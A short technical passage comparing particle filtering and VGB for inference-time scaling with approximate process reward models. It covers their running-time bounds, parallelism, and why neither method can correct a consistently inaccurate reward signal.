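*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) compares the running times of particle filtering and VGB when each prefix's score nearly matches the average score of its continuations. For solutions of T steps, the permitted mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The time bound then grows with T² for particle filtering and T³ for VGB. Halving the error in the output distribution doubles the bound for particle filtering but adds only a little to VGB's. Particle filtering can also extend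 all its particles at once, whereas VGB has to make its moves one after another.

Neither method can correct a PRM that is consistently wrong. Giannone and colleagues say their remedy can reduce overconfidence but can't repair a consistently inaccurate signal, and they find that its benefit shrinks as the number of particles grows. VGB has the same weakness when there is no exact final check, as is usually the case in mathematics. If the PRM scored both $57.60 and $60 at 0.9 in the coat problem, the scores would do little to move the walk away from the mistaken step, and it would return $57.60 about half the time.
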